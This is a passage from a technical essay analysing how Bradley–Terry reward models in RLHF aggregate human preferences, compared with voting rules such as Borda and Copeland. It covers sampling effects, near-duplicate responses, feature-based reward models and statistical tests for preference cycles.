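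When win probabilities are far from 50 per cent, fitting log-odds directly gives different ratings from a Bradley–Terry fit. *The Network HHD* (2020) splits the log-odds in a network of win probabilities into a cyclic part and an arbitrage-free part, in which the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. In one of its examples, A beats B with probability 0.99, B beats C with 0.99, and C beats A with 0.49. Splitting the log-odds puts A about 1.55 above B. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same probabilities puts A only 0.76 above B, which predicts that A beats B 68 per cent of the time rather than the 99 per cent in the data.

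Bradley–Terry and the log-odds split can also rank the options differently. If 99 per cent prefer A to C, 90 per cent prefer B to C and 55 per cent prefer B to A, then B has 1.45 wins and A has 1.44, so Bradley–Terry ranks B first. The log-odds split ranks A first, because going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the log-odds a lot even though it adds few votes. Reward training ranks the options by total wins, as the Borda count does.

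### What policy training does to a small gap

Red leads blue by only about 0.31, but policy training can turn that into near-certainty because, as noted earlier, it multiplies each response's original probability by *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>. This rule comes from looking for the policy *π*, a probability for each response, that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

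The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, which measures how far the policy has moved. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Collecting the terms inside one logarithm turns the objective into (log *Z*)/*β* minus 1/*β* times the KL divergence of *π* from *π*\*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so *π*\* is the only maximiser. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, but its *β* multiplies the penalty. A large *β* there means a cautious policy, the opposite of its meaning here, so a reader comparing papers has to check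 which convention each one uses.

Suppose the base model produces the three colours equally often.

| *β* | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.3% | 37.8% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 82.1% | 17.9% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

At *β* = 1 the odds of red over blue are 58 to 42, the same as the model's. At *β* = 20 the policy almost always answers red, although three of the five people prefer blue. The second stage correctly optimises the reward it was given, but that reward does not reflect the majority's preference for blue.

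The result also depends on the base model. The formula gives the response with the highest Borda score the largest boost relative to its original probability, but that response may still not be the most likely one. If the base model produced blue ten times as often as red, red would overtake blue only when *β* exceeded about 7.5. A small *β* therefore softens the effect of the aggregation rule, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that it does so by compromising between a pretrained model, which is not guaranteed to be aligned, and a model that always gives the response with the highest win rate. The majority preference for blue plays no part in this compromise.

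They also worry about perfectly balanced cycles, where the ideal rewards are equal. In practice, chance will put one response slightly ahead, and the policy will favour it for no good reason. With two-to-one majorities around a cycle of three and 100 comparisons per pair, the gap between two fitted rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.15. At *β* = 20, a gap of that size gives odds of about 22 to 1 in favour of the response with the higher reward. Someone looking only at the finished policy would see a strong preference that no group of annotators holds. A stronger penalty or more comparisons would shrink the odds.

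### When the rewards are finite

The proof assumed that the loss has a minimum, but for some tables it has none. Ford's condition, which Hamilton and colleagues adopt, guarantees a minimum. It requires that however we divide the responses into two groups, some response in each group has beaten a response in the other at least once. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other. In the colour example, green never beats red, but green sometimes beats blue and blue sometimes beats red, so a chain leads from green to red.

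For a full table, Aldous and Kolesnik give a test for finite rewards that needs only the win totals. Any *k* responses share *k*(*k* − 1)/2 wins among themselves. Finite rewards exist if, for every *k* smaller than the number of responses, the *k* lowest totals add up to more than *k*(*k* − 1)/2. Green's total of 0.4 exceeds 0, and green and blue's combined 1.6 exceeds 1, so finite rewards exist for the colours.

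They would fail if the two people who like red best had ranked blue second and green last. Green would then have no wins, and training would lower its reward without limit. Blue's reward would exceed red's by a gap approaching log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Those two people therefore get red ranked first by placing green above blue, whether or not they intend to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda equivalence gives annotators this kind of incentive to misreport. Here the same two votes also create the whole residual, since without them the model could fit every pair arbitrarily closely.

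When some rewards are infinite or undetermined, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* suggests reporting each competitor's average predicted chance of beating the others. When all pairs are compared equally often, these averages rank the competitors in the same order as their win–loss records. In the altered colour example, the averages would be 80 per cent for blue, 70 per cent for red and zero for green.

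The more usual remedy is a small penalty on large rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues add *λ*/2 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss, which guarantees a unique minimum. Each response's observed wins then exceed its predicted wins by an amount proportional to its reward, so the residual is no longer a pure circulation. The rewards still follow the Borda order, and adding a circulation to the data still doesn't change them.

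The developer's choice of penalty *λ* determines the size of some gaps, even when the annotators determine the order. If every annotator ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, and the loss is summed over the three pairs, the gap between neighbours is about 1.8 at *λ* = 0.1 and 3.4 at *λ* = 0.01. Policy training then multiplies that gap by *β*.

Real preference data are much further from the ideal than any of these tables. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the formula's use in reward modelling with its use in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. Chatbot Arena had about 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating a separate score for each. A typical reward-modelling dataset has *N*/2 comparisons for *N* responses, so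 each response is compared only once. Fitting a separate reward to each response would be useless there, because the gap between winner and loser would grow without limit and nothing would connect the rewards in one pair with those in another. A reward model can learn from such data only by predicting rewards from features of the text, so that a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of similar responses.

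## How sampling, labelling and features change the fitted ranking

A Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda order when annotators compare every pair equally often, the developer knows the exact share of votes on each pair, and each response can have any reward. Real training meets none of these conditions, and each failure can change which colour wins.

### Which pairs annotators compare

Suppose annotators compare red with blue *w* times as often as they compare each of the other pairs. The training loss then counts that pair *w* times. Write *r<sub>R</sub>*, *r<sub>B</sub>* and *r<sub>G</sub>* for the rewards of red, blue and green. At the minimum, the slopes for red and blue are zero:

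$$w\,[\sigma(r_R-r_B)-0.4]+[\sigma(r_R-r_G)-1]=0,$$

$$w\,[\sigma(r_B-r_R)-0.6]+[\sigma(r_B-r_G)-0.6]=0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$w\,[2\sigma(r_R-r_B)-1]+[\sigma(r_R-r_G)-\sigma(r_B-r_G)]=0.4-0.2w.$$

Both brackets on the left are positive if red has the higher reward and negative if blue does. The right-hand side is positive when *w* is below 2 and negative when it is above 2. Red therefore gets the higher reward if annotators compare red with blue less than twice as often as each other pair, and blue gets it if they compare them more than twice as often. The 0.4 is the difference between red's share of the votes against green (100 per cent) and blue's (60 per cent), and the 0.2 is blue's lead over red when people choose between the two.

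| Red–blue comparisons, relative to each other pair | Predicted share preferring blue to red | Fitted winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | red |
| 2 | 50% | tie |
| 4 | 55% | blue |
| 10 | 58% | blue |

The true share is 60 per cent in every row. Policy training magnifies the change. With the base model from the previous section and *β* = 20, equal sampling makes red almost certain, but comparing red with blue four times as often gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of blue.

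HodgeRank, the least-squares method described earlier, switches at the same point because it takes a weighted average of two estimates of red's lead over blue. The direct estimate is −0.2. The indirect estimate, through green, is 0.8, since red leads green by 1 and blue leads green by 0.2. The weight on the direct estimate is the number of red–blue comparisons, and the weight on the indirect one is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of red–green comparisons and *b* the number of blue–green comparisons. Blue leads if the first weight is more than four times the second. If the two estimates agreed, the weights would make no difference, so sampling can change the ranking only because the data contain a cycle or, more exactly for a Bradley–Terry model, a cyclic component in the log-odds. Without one, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the data determine the rewards.

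Developers usually get their pairs by sampling responses from a language model. Halpern and colleagues show that if both responses in a pair are independent draws from the same distribution, the fit still follows a Borda order, with each response scored by how often it is preferred to a random draw from that distribution. If green makes up a share *g* of the draws, red's score minus blue's is 0.4*g* − 0.1(1 − *g*), counting a response against itself as a tie. Red therefore ranks above blue only if the language model produces green more than a fifth of the time.

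This creates a feedback loop. In the previous section, a policy trained on the equal-sampling rewards at *β* = 1 produced green 10.9 per cent of the time. If the developer draws the next batch of comparisons from that policy and fits a new reward to them alone, blue will rank first instead of red, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. Red's lead depended on comparisons with green, and the first round of training removed most of the green responses.

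### Near-duplicate responses

Adding copies of a response changes the mix of opponents in the same way. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often and cannot tell copies of red apart, so votes between those copies split evenly. With three reds, one blue and one green, green is exactly a fifth of the set and red ties with blue. Adding a fourth red puts blue ahead. Adding copies of green, which nobody ranks first, helps red.

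A developer can merge exact copies, but language models mostly produce paraphrases. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang addressed these in 2025, in work that Halpern and colleagues summarise. They call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the rewards of all the responses already in the set, a condition that ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does not meet.

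Their remedy gives each response a weight *w*(*y*), the fraction of the response space that lies closer to *y* than to any other response in the set. Paraphrases share a region, so each of them gets a small weight. The loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses and adds a penalty on large rewards:

$$-\sum_{y\neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

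Procaccia and colleagues prove that this version is robust if vote shares change gradually as responses change. Under that condition, two nearly identical responses must split the votes about evenly, which rules out the earlier example where all five people preferred the original blue to its copy.

The new fit still follows a Borda order, with the weights in place of the sampling shares. Red now wins if green's region takes up more than a fifth of the space, so the winner depends on the choice of space. Suppose the embedding, the map from responses to points, places the colours on a line from 0 to 1, with green at 0.1, red at 0.5 and blue at 0.8. Green's region runs from 0 to 0.3, and red wins. If the embedding puts red at 0.2 instead, green's region runs only from 0 to 0.15, and blue wins. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. The developer no longer has to detect duplicates,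 but has to decide which responses count as close.

Maximal lotteries also have this problem. Exact clones do not affect them, an advantage mentioned earlier, but Halpern and colleagues note that approximate clones can change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

### One label per pair, or the majority's label

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice on each pair, every share in the training data becomes 0 or 1. A response's wins then equal the number of rivals it beats by majority, so the fit ranks responses by that number, as Copeland's rule does. Blue has two majority wins, red one and green none, so the fit ranks blue first.

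Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that ordinary practice already works like this. A second label for each pair would double the cost, so most pairs get only one, which is also a share of 0 or 1. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs and the labels may form cycles. They then prove that the fit ranks the Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the majority ranking if the majorities are consistent. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well despite following the Borda count.

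Their proof sets the slopes of the loss to zero, which requires finite rewards. A Condorcet winner in such data has no losses, so its reward is infinite, but the conclusion still holds with the small penalty on large rewards described in the previous section. A shorter argument applies when the labels agree with some ranking. A model that can give each response any reward can then fit all the labels, and its loss approaches zero only if its rewards follow that ranking. This argument doesn't need equal numbers of comparisons, but the result for the full Copeland order does, because the responses in a cycle no longer tie when one pair has more labels than the others.

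A more serious limitation is that each pair has only one label, so the "majority" is one person's choice. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair of colours, for example, the theorem identifies the winner among those labels, which may not be the colour that would win if everyone who could have labelled the pairs had done so.

| Labels | Probability | Fitted winner |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | blue |
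| Red beats blue and green | 40% | red |
| Red beats green, green beats blue, blue beats red | 24% | three-way tie |

Although blue is the Condorcet winner in the population, red is slightly more likely than blue to be the Condorcet winner in the labels. Using the majority label from several people per pair would help, but the results would improve slowly as more people were added. With 101 independent judgements on each pair, blue would win both its contests about 96 per cent of the time.

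Generalisation weakens the explanation further, because single labels produce Copeland's rule only when the model can fit each prompt separately, and reward models are useful because they generalise across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts each have a red, a blue and a green response, one person labels each pair, and the reward model gives every response of the same colour the same score. About 600 of the thousand red–blue labels favour blue, and the total loss is about a thousand times the loss for the full population. The fitted ranking is therefore the Borda order again, with red first.

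When the labels for a prompt come from one contractor's ranking, as they did for InstructGPT, the theorem guarantees only that a sufficiently flexible model will reproduce that ranking.

Xiao and colleagues recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several judgements per pair. Majority labels put Condorcet winners first, but they remove the difference between green's unanimous loss to red and its three-to-two loss to blue. A developer who wants blue to win has to accept both this and the violation of reinforcement described earlier.

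### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

A reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so it cannot adjust each one independently. In the simplest case, the features are fixed and training learns only their weights. If *x*(*y*) lists the features of response *y* and *θ* lists the weights, the reward is

$$r_\theta(y)=\theta\cdot x(y).$$

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies this case under generous conditions. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, and the developer sees every annotator's full ranking. The paper proves that fitting can still fail two requirements for a wide family of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted ranking places it higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires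 that if the majorities agree with a ranking that some choice of weights can produce, the fit returns that ranking.

The unrestricted fit at least satisfies the first, since a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. The counterexample from Ge and colleagues uses six responses, but four are enough. Suppose two annotators care only about the first feature below and a third annotator cares only about the second.

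| Response | First feature | Second feature | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 1 | −0.017 |
| R | 19 | −8 | 0.57 |
| S | 20 | −20 | 0.82 |

Q is better than P on both features, so all three annotators prefer it, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks it below P. The fitted weights are about 0.022 for the first feature and −0.019 for the second, although no annotator wants less of the second feature.

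The cause is the comparison between R and S. Two of the three annotators prefer S, so the fit needs a clear gap between them. On the first feature, R and S differ by only 1, while both are about 20 above P. A first weight large enough to separate S from R would therefore put both much too far above P. A negative weight on the second feature separates them with less loss. It introduces a small error on P and Q, but they are so close together that this barely increases the loss. The majority preferences contain no cycle and rank the responses S, R, Q, P, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency.

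Ge and colleagues show that training on majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can violate Pareto optimality. Such a rule treats unanimous and narrow votes alike, so when no weights can reproduce all the majorities, it may reverse a unanimous one. Even Kemeny's rule is no longer Pareto optimal when restricted to rankings that some weights can produce.

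"Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback" proposes a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that can go there without contradicting a unanimous preference or producing a ranking the reward model can't represent, and picks the one with the most majority wins. The final ranking respects every unanimous preference, and it matches the majority on every pair whenever the model can represent such a ranking. Finding it takes a modest number of linear programs. But the developer must know the majority preference on every pair and which pairs are unanimous, and preference datasets seldom contain either.

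### Larger models and better coverage

Pareto optimality can still fail with a more flexible reward model. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on their parameters. Their counterexamples need more responses as the model becomes more flexible. A polynomial of degree *d* needs *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. For a given set of responses, a flexible enough model can still give each response its own reward and recover the Borda order.

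They also change the data and keep the linear reward. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the fit satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, even for responses outside the training data. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the reason takes a few lines. Let *z* be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The loss splits into

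$$\log(1+e^{-z})=-\frac{z}{2}+\log\!\left(e^{z/2}+e^{-z/2}\right).$$

The last term is the same whichever response the annotator prefers. Averaged over all directions, it depends only on the length of *θ*. The annotators' choices therefore affect the direction of *θ* only through −*z*/2. The best direction is the sum of the annotators' own weight vectors, each scaled to length 1. If every annotator's weights favour Q over P, this sum also favours Q over P.

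In the four-response example, uniform coverage would give weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and P, Q, R and S would score 0, 1.2, 30 and 20. Q would then rank above P, as all three annotators prefer, but R would rank above S, although two of the three prefer S. Hollender and Kraiczy confirm that pairwise majority consistency can fail in this setting. The abstract for the ICLR conference version of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* had stated, without this exception, that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees".

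The choice of units also affects the fitted ranking. If the developer records the first feature in units a tenth as large, its values become ten times bigger, while the annotators' rankings stay the same. But a dataset that contains every direction equally often is now a different dataset, and with weights of 2 to 1 the scores become 0, 3, 372 and 380. S ranks first again, and the fit matches all the majorities.

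How much unanimity matters depends on who the voters are. Thousands of annotators rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each treated as a voter. If the reward model violates unanimity in that case, it ranks a response above one that is better by every principle, which would be hard to defend.

### When training learns the features

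In most reward models, training also adjusts the features, which determine which responses the model can tell apart. Dong and colleagues measure the effect by splitting the excess loss, meaning the training loss above that of a model that predicts every share exactly. Write *p̄* for the true share on a pair of responses. Write *p̃* for the average of *p̄* over all pairs that look the same to the model, and *σ*(Δ*r*) for the share the rewards predict. Then

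$$L(r)-L^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

Each KL divergence here compares two probabilities of preferring the first response. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information the features discard. The second is the agreement cost from the previous section, calculated after merging the responses the model cannot distinguish. The split is exact because *p̃* is an average of *p̄* over the pairs that the model must treat alike.

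Their example gives features to the three responses in the two-to-one cycle from the first section, whose log-odds sum to 3 log 2: A has (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). A model given only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. One of them beats B and the other loses to B by the same amount, so *p̃* is a half everywhere. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison between different responses. A model given both features has no embedding loss, but its best fit is still equal rewards, at an agreement cost of 0.057. Adding the second feature therefore makes the cycle visible in *p̃* but leaves the total loss and the rewards unchanged.

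The colour example shows that features can also determine which option ranks first. The table applies the formula to this example, with all three pairs compared equally often.

| What the model can distinguish | Fitted order | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three colours | red, blue, green | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only green from the others | red and blue level, then green | 0.116 | 0 | 0.116 |
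| Only red from the others | red, then blue and green level | 0.190 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Only blue from the others | blue, then red and green level | 0.231 | 0 | 0.231 |

A model that cannot tell red from blue does almost as well as one that can, because the full model ranks them in the opposite order to the majority. Only the features with the highest loss put blue first, so a developer who chooses features for low training loss will not choose them.

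Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on both terms. The agreement cost is at least one eighteenth of the average, over random triples, of the squared cycle sum times the smallest *p̃*(1 − *p̃*) in the triple. In their three-response example, where sampling can pair a response with itself, this bound is only 0.012, while the true cost is 0.038. Under mild conditions, richer features lower the bound on the embedding loss and raise a bound on the agreement cost. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate number of features is often best.

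The researchers test this on simulated annotators and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot dialogues). The simulated annotators combine a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differs between types of annotator, and noise. For the real data, the researchers use a pretrained sentence encoder to turn each item into features, then fit one score to each group of items with the same features. In all four cases, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as they add dimensions. The total is often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

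The first two trends support the theory, but the third needs another explanation. A model with more features can still fit any reward it could fit without them, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise as features are added. If the measured total rises, either the fitted rewards were not the best ones or the estimates are noisy. The researchers fit their rewards by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped too early. In the same test on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, they keep the policy fixed and average its implied rewards within each group. This does not guarantee the best fit at each dimension. Richer features could still do worse on new data through overfitting, but that problem is separate from cycles.

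Dong and colleagues also simulate ten rounds of alternately fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards high scores. The total excess loss grows over the rounds. In their model, each round multiplies a response's probability under the previous round's policy by *e*<sup>*βr*</sup>. The policy can therefore stop changing only when every response still in use has the same reward, which means the reward model no longer ranks them. Keeping a penalty for moving away from a fixed base model avoids this particular outcome.

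### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

A developer can test for most of these effects by refitting the data in a slightly different way and seeing whether the order changes.

1. **Count the comparisons for each pair.** Refit with every compared pair weighted equally, then with the weight of each close pair doubled and halved. If the winner changes, the sampling plan helped to choose it. For the colours, doubling the red–blue weight is enough to produce a tie.
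2. **Compare each fitted order with the direct vote.** List the pairs where annotators prefer one response and the model gives the other a higher reward, starting with those that have the most judgements. Red and blue would be on this list.
3. **Group near-duplicates.** Give each group the total weight of one response and refit. Repeat with a second embedding, since the first may have drawn the groups in a way that favours one answer.
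4. **Keep the individual judgements.** Fit once to the vote shares and once to majority labels. A difference between the two winners is a difference between Borda and Copeland, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.
5. **Look for reversed unanimous pairs.** Any pair on which several annotators all agree and the model disagrees points to a problem with the features or the coverage, because a free score for each response would rarely make that mistake.
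6. **Fit free scores to the same responses.** If they have a much lower loss than the reward model, the features are discarding information. If both losses are similar and well above the loss of predicting each pair's share exactly, most of the misfit is disagreement that no single score can represent.

The last three checks need several judgements per pair, and the last also needs at least three responses per prompt, which a dataset like HelpSteer3 does not have. A developer can collect a separate audit sample instead. Ten judgements on each of the six pairs, for 300 prompts with four responses each, come to 18,000 judgements, compared with more than 120,000 for HelpSteer3. The developer can also use the repeated judgements to test whether the sample's cycles are larger than chance would produce.

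## Testing whether the data contain cycles beyond chance

A cycle in a table of votes may reflect people's real preferences or only chance in a small sample. Developers rarely collect the data needed to tell which. Most preference datasets could not show a cycle within a single prompt even if people's preferences contained many cycles.

### What a dataset can reveal

A prompt with only two responses cannot show a cycle, and neither can one annotator's ranking of a whole list. In ranked data, a majority cycle can appear only after the analyst pools rankings from at least three people.

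The table applies this to six sources of preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) describes Chatbot Arena and SHP-2, a collection of posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

| Dataset | Responses per prompt | Who judges them | Possible cycles within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
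| InstructGPT comparisons | 4 to 9 | One contractor ranks the whole set | Only if several contractors rank the same set |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | Three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5 | None |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | Three to five annotators compare the pair | None |
| MultiPref | 2 | Four annotators compare the pair | None |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | One user votes | None, though the language models can form a cycle |
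| SHP-2 | About 5 on average | Forum users' votes give each comment a score | None |

SHP-2 has about 4.8 million responses to 900,000 prompts, but its preferences cannot form cycles. Its creators inferred them, counting comment A as preferred to comment B if A appeared later and still had a higher score. A cycle would therefore require a comment to have a higher score than itself. The same problem affects nearly all of the dataset that Jahan and colleagues built, which has 1.3 million comparisons on 300,000 questions. Most of these come from SHP-2, since the other two sources contain only about 50,000 comparisons between them.

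Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2, both of which have two responses per prompt. People with consistent preferences must disagree for their pooled votes to form a cycle, but disagreement about a single pair is also compatible with a Bradley–Terry model.

To test for cycles, an analyst needs at least three responses to the same prompt, votes on every pair among them, and several independent votes per pair. The data should identify the annotators and include every judgement. HelpSteer3 keeps only the three judgements that agree best, which would make each majority seem stronger than it is. The order in which annotators see the two responses should also be random. If the screen always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C and C to the left of A, and every annotator picks the response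 on the left, their votes will form a unanimous cycle.

### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer A to C. The majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C. If three different people each judge one pair, their answers form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, for a total of 24 per cent. Coin tosses would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

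With more votes per pair, let *q* be the chance that the majority on a pair matches the true order. If *q* is the same for all three pairs and the votes are independent, the chance of a majority cycle is

$$q^2(1-q)+(1-q)^2q=q(1-q).$$

| Votes per pair | Chance that one majority is right | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 68% | 22% |
| 25 | 85% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

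If opinion is evenly split on every pair, the chance that the majority preferences among three items form a cycle is 25 per cent for any odd number of votes per pair. Counting cycles among single votes therefore gives almost no evidence of whether people have a shared order. An analyst would need about 15,000 separate triples of responses to reliably distinguish a rate of 24 per cent from one of 25 per cent. A real cycle is also hard to detect, because even if two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, single votes form a cycle only a third of the time.

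The chance rate also depends on how people vote. If three annotators each submit a complete ranking at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or 5.6 per cent. With very many annotators, the rate rises to 8.8 per cent. A rate of 15 per cent would therefore be low for separate votes on nearly tied pairs but surprisingly high for pooled rankings.

### Counting circular triads

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith devised the classic test in 1940, for one person who judges every pair among *m* items. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three items whose choices form a cycle. In every other set of three, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with *w<sub>i</sub>* wins plays that part in *w<sub>i</sub>*(*w<sub>i</sub>* − 1)/2 sets, so the number of circular triads is

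$$d=\binom{m}{3}-\sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

Nine responses form 84 sets of three. A perfectly consistent annotator produces no circular triads, and one who chooses by coin toss produces 21 on average. The maximum is 30. The number of circular triads also determines the cyclic share of the squared margins discussed earlier, which is 26 per cent with no circular triads and 78 per cent with 21.

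The usual test compares the data with coin tosses. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish that chose between three males, counted the choices as transitive if consistent orders occurred more often than six times in eight, the rate expected from coin tosses. Such a test can show that someone is not choosing at random, but it can't show whether the remaining cycles exceed what a person with a clear but imperfectly expressed order would produce. Someone fitting a reward model needs to know the latter.

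### Testing the Bradley–Terry fit

A likelihood-ratio test uses the Bradley–Terry model itself as the baseline. The analyst fits one reward per response, then compares the fit with a model that gives every pair its own free probability. With *n<sub>ij</sub>* votes on a pair and an observed share of *p̂<sub>ij</sub>*, the test statistic is

$$G=2\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

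*G* is twice the number of votes times the excess training loss per vote. The free model has *m*(*m* − 1)/2 parameters and Bradley–Terry has *m* − 1, so if Bradley–Terry is correct and there are many votes, *G* follows a chi-squared distribution with (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom. The space of cycles in a full table has the same number of dimensions.

For the five people in the colour example, the excess loss was 0.111 per vote. With 15 votes, *G* is about 3.3, below the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. Ten votes per pair with the same shares would raise *G* to 6.7, enough to reject Bradley–Terry. The table shows roughly how many independent votes per pair give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it.

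| True preferences | Majority cycle? | Votes needed per pair |
|---|---|---|
| The colour example | no | 12 |
| Two to one around a cycle | yes | 23 |
| 60 per cent for A over B, B over C and A over C | no | 600 |

The colours are the easiest case to detect, even though they have no majority cycle, because the test measures the cyclic component of the log-odds and theirs is large. The last case has a small cyclic component, because two steps of 60 per cent should combine to give 69 per cent under Bradley–Terry. A rejection therefore means that no set of rewards fits the vote shares. The analyst needs another test to find out whether the majorities form a cycle.

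### Testing for majority cycles

Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that if people prefer A to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, they prefer A to C at least half the time. In most tests, the analyst assumes that this condition holds and looks for evidence against it. An analyst who finds none has learned little, since a small dataset would seldom provide such evidence even if the condition were false.

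Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, takes as the null hypothesis that the condition fails, rather than that it holds, and rejects it only if the data are clearly transitive. For each set of three items, the test calculates twice the drop in log-likelihood when the true shares are forced to form a cycle. If the smallest result across all the sets exceeds 4.23, the analyst can conclude at the 5 per cent level that the majorities are transitive. Toyoda proves that this threshold does not depend on the number of items.

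If votes split 60 to 40 on all three pairs, 100 votes per pair give a statistic of 4.03, just below the threshold, and 110 votes per pair give 4.43. The colour example gives the same figures because only blue's three-to-two win over green prevents a cycle. With the colour shares and 200 votes per pair, an analyst would reject both Bradley–Terry and the hypothesis that a majority cycle exists. With five people, the analyst could reject neither.

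In Toyoda's simulations with 3 to 15 items and 100 to 900 votes per pair, the test gave a false result of transitivity in about 5 per cent of the hardest cases. An earlier method by Haddenhorst and colleagues made this error much more often when some pairs were exactly tied, a case its theory excludes. But Toyoda's test requires independent votes and the same number of votes for every pair, and real preference data often meet neither requirement.

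### Resampling and prediction

Resampling makes a standard threshold unnecessary. The analyst fits a Bradley–Terry model, simulates many datasets from it with the same number of votes on each pair, and refits the model to each. If only 2 per cent of the simulated datasets have a *G* at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The same simulations can provide a baseline for the number of majority cycles.

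The audit sample suggested in the previous section has ten votes on each of six pairs for 300 prompts. A single prompt has too few votes for a firm conclusion, but the analyst can add up the 300 statistics to get a total with 900 degrees of freedom. With ten votes on an evenly split pair, however, the statistic averages about 5 per cent more than the chi-squared formula predicts. Over 900 degrees of freedom, that adds about 45 to the total, which is more than its standard deviation of 42. An analyst using the formula could therefore find evidence of cycles where there are none. The simulations allow for this because they contain the same inflation.

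If the same annotators judge several pairs, their votes are not independent, and the simulation has to reproduce that dependence too. The end of this section shows how to do this for complete rankings.

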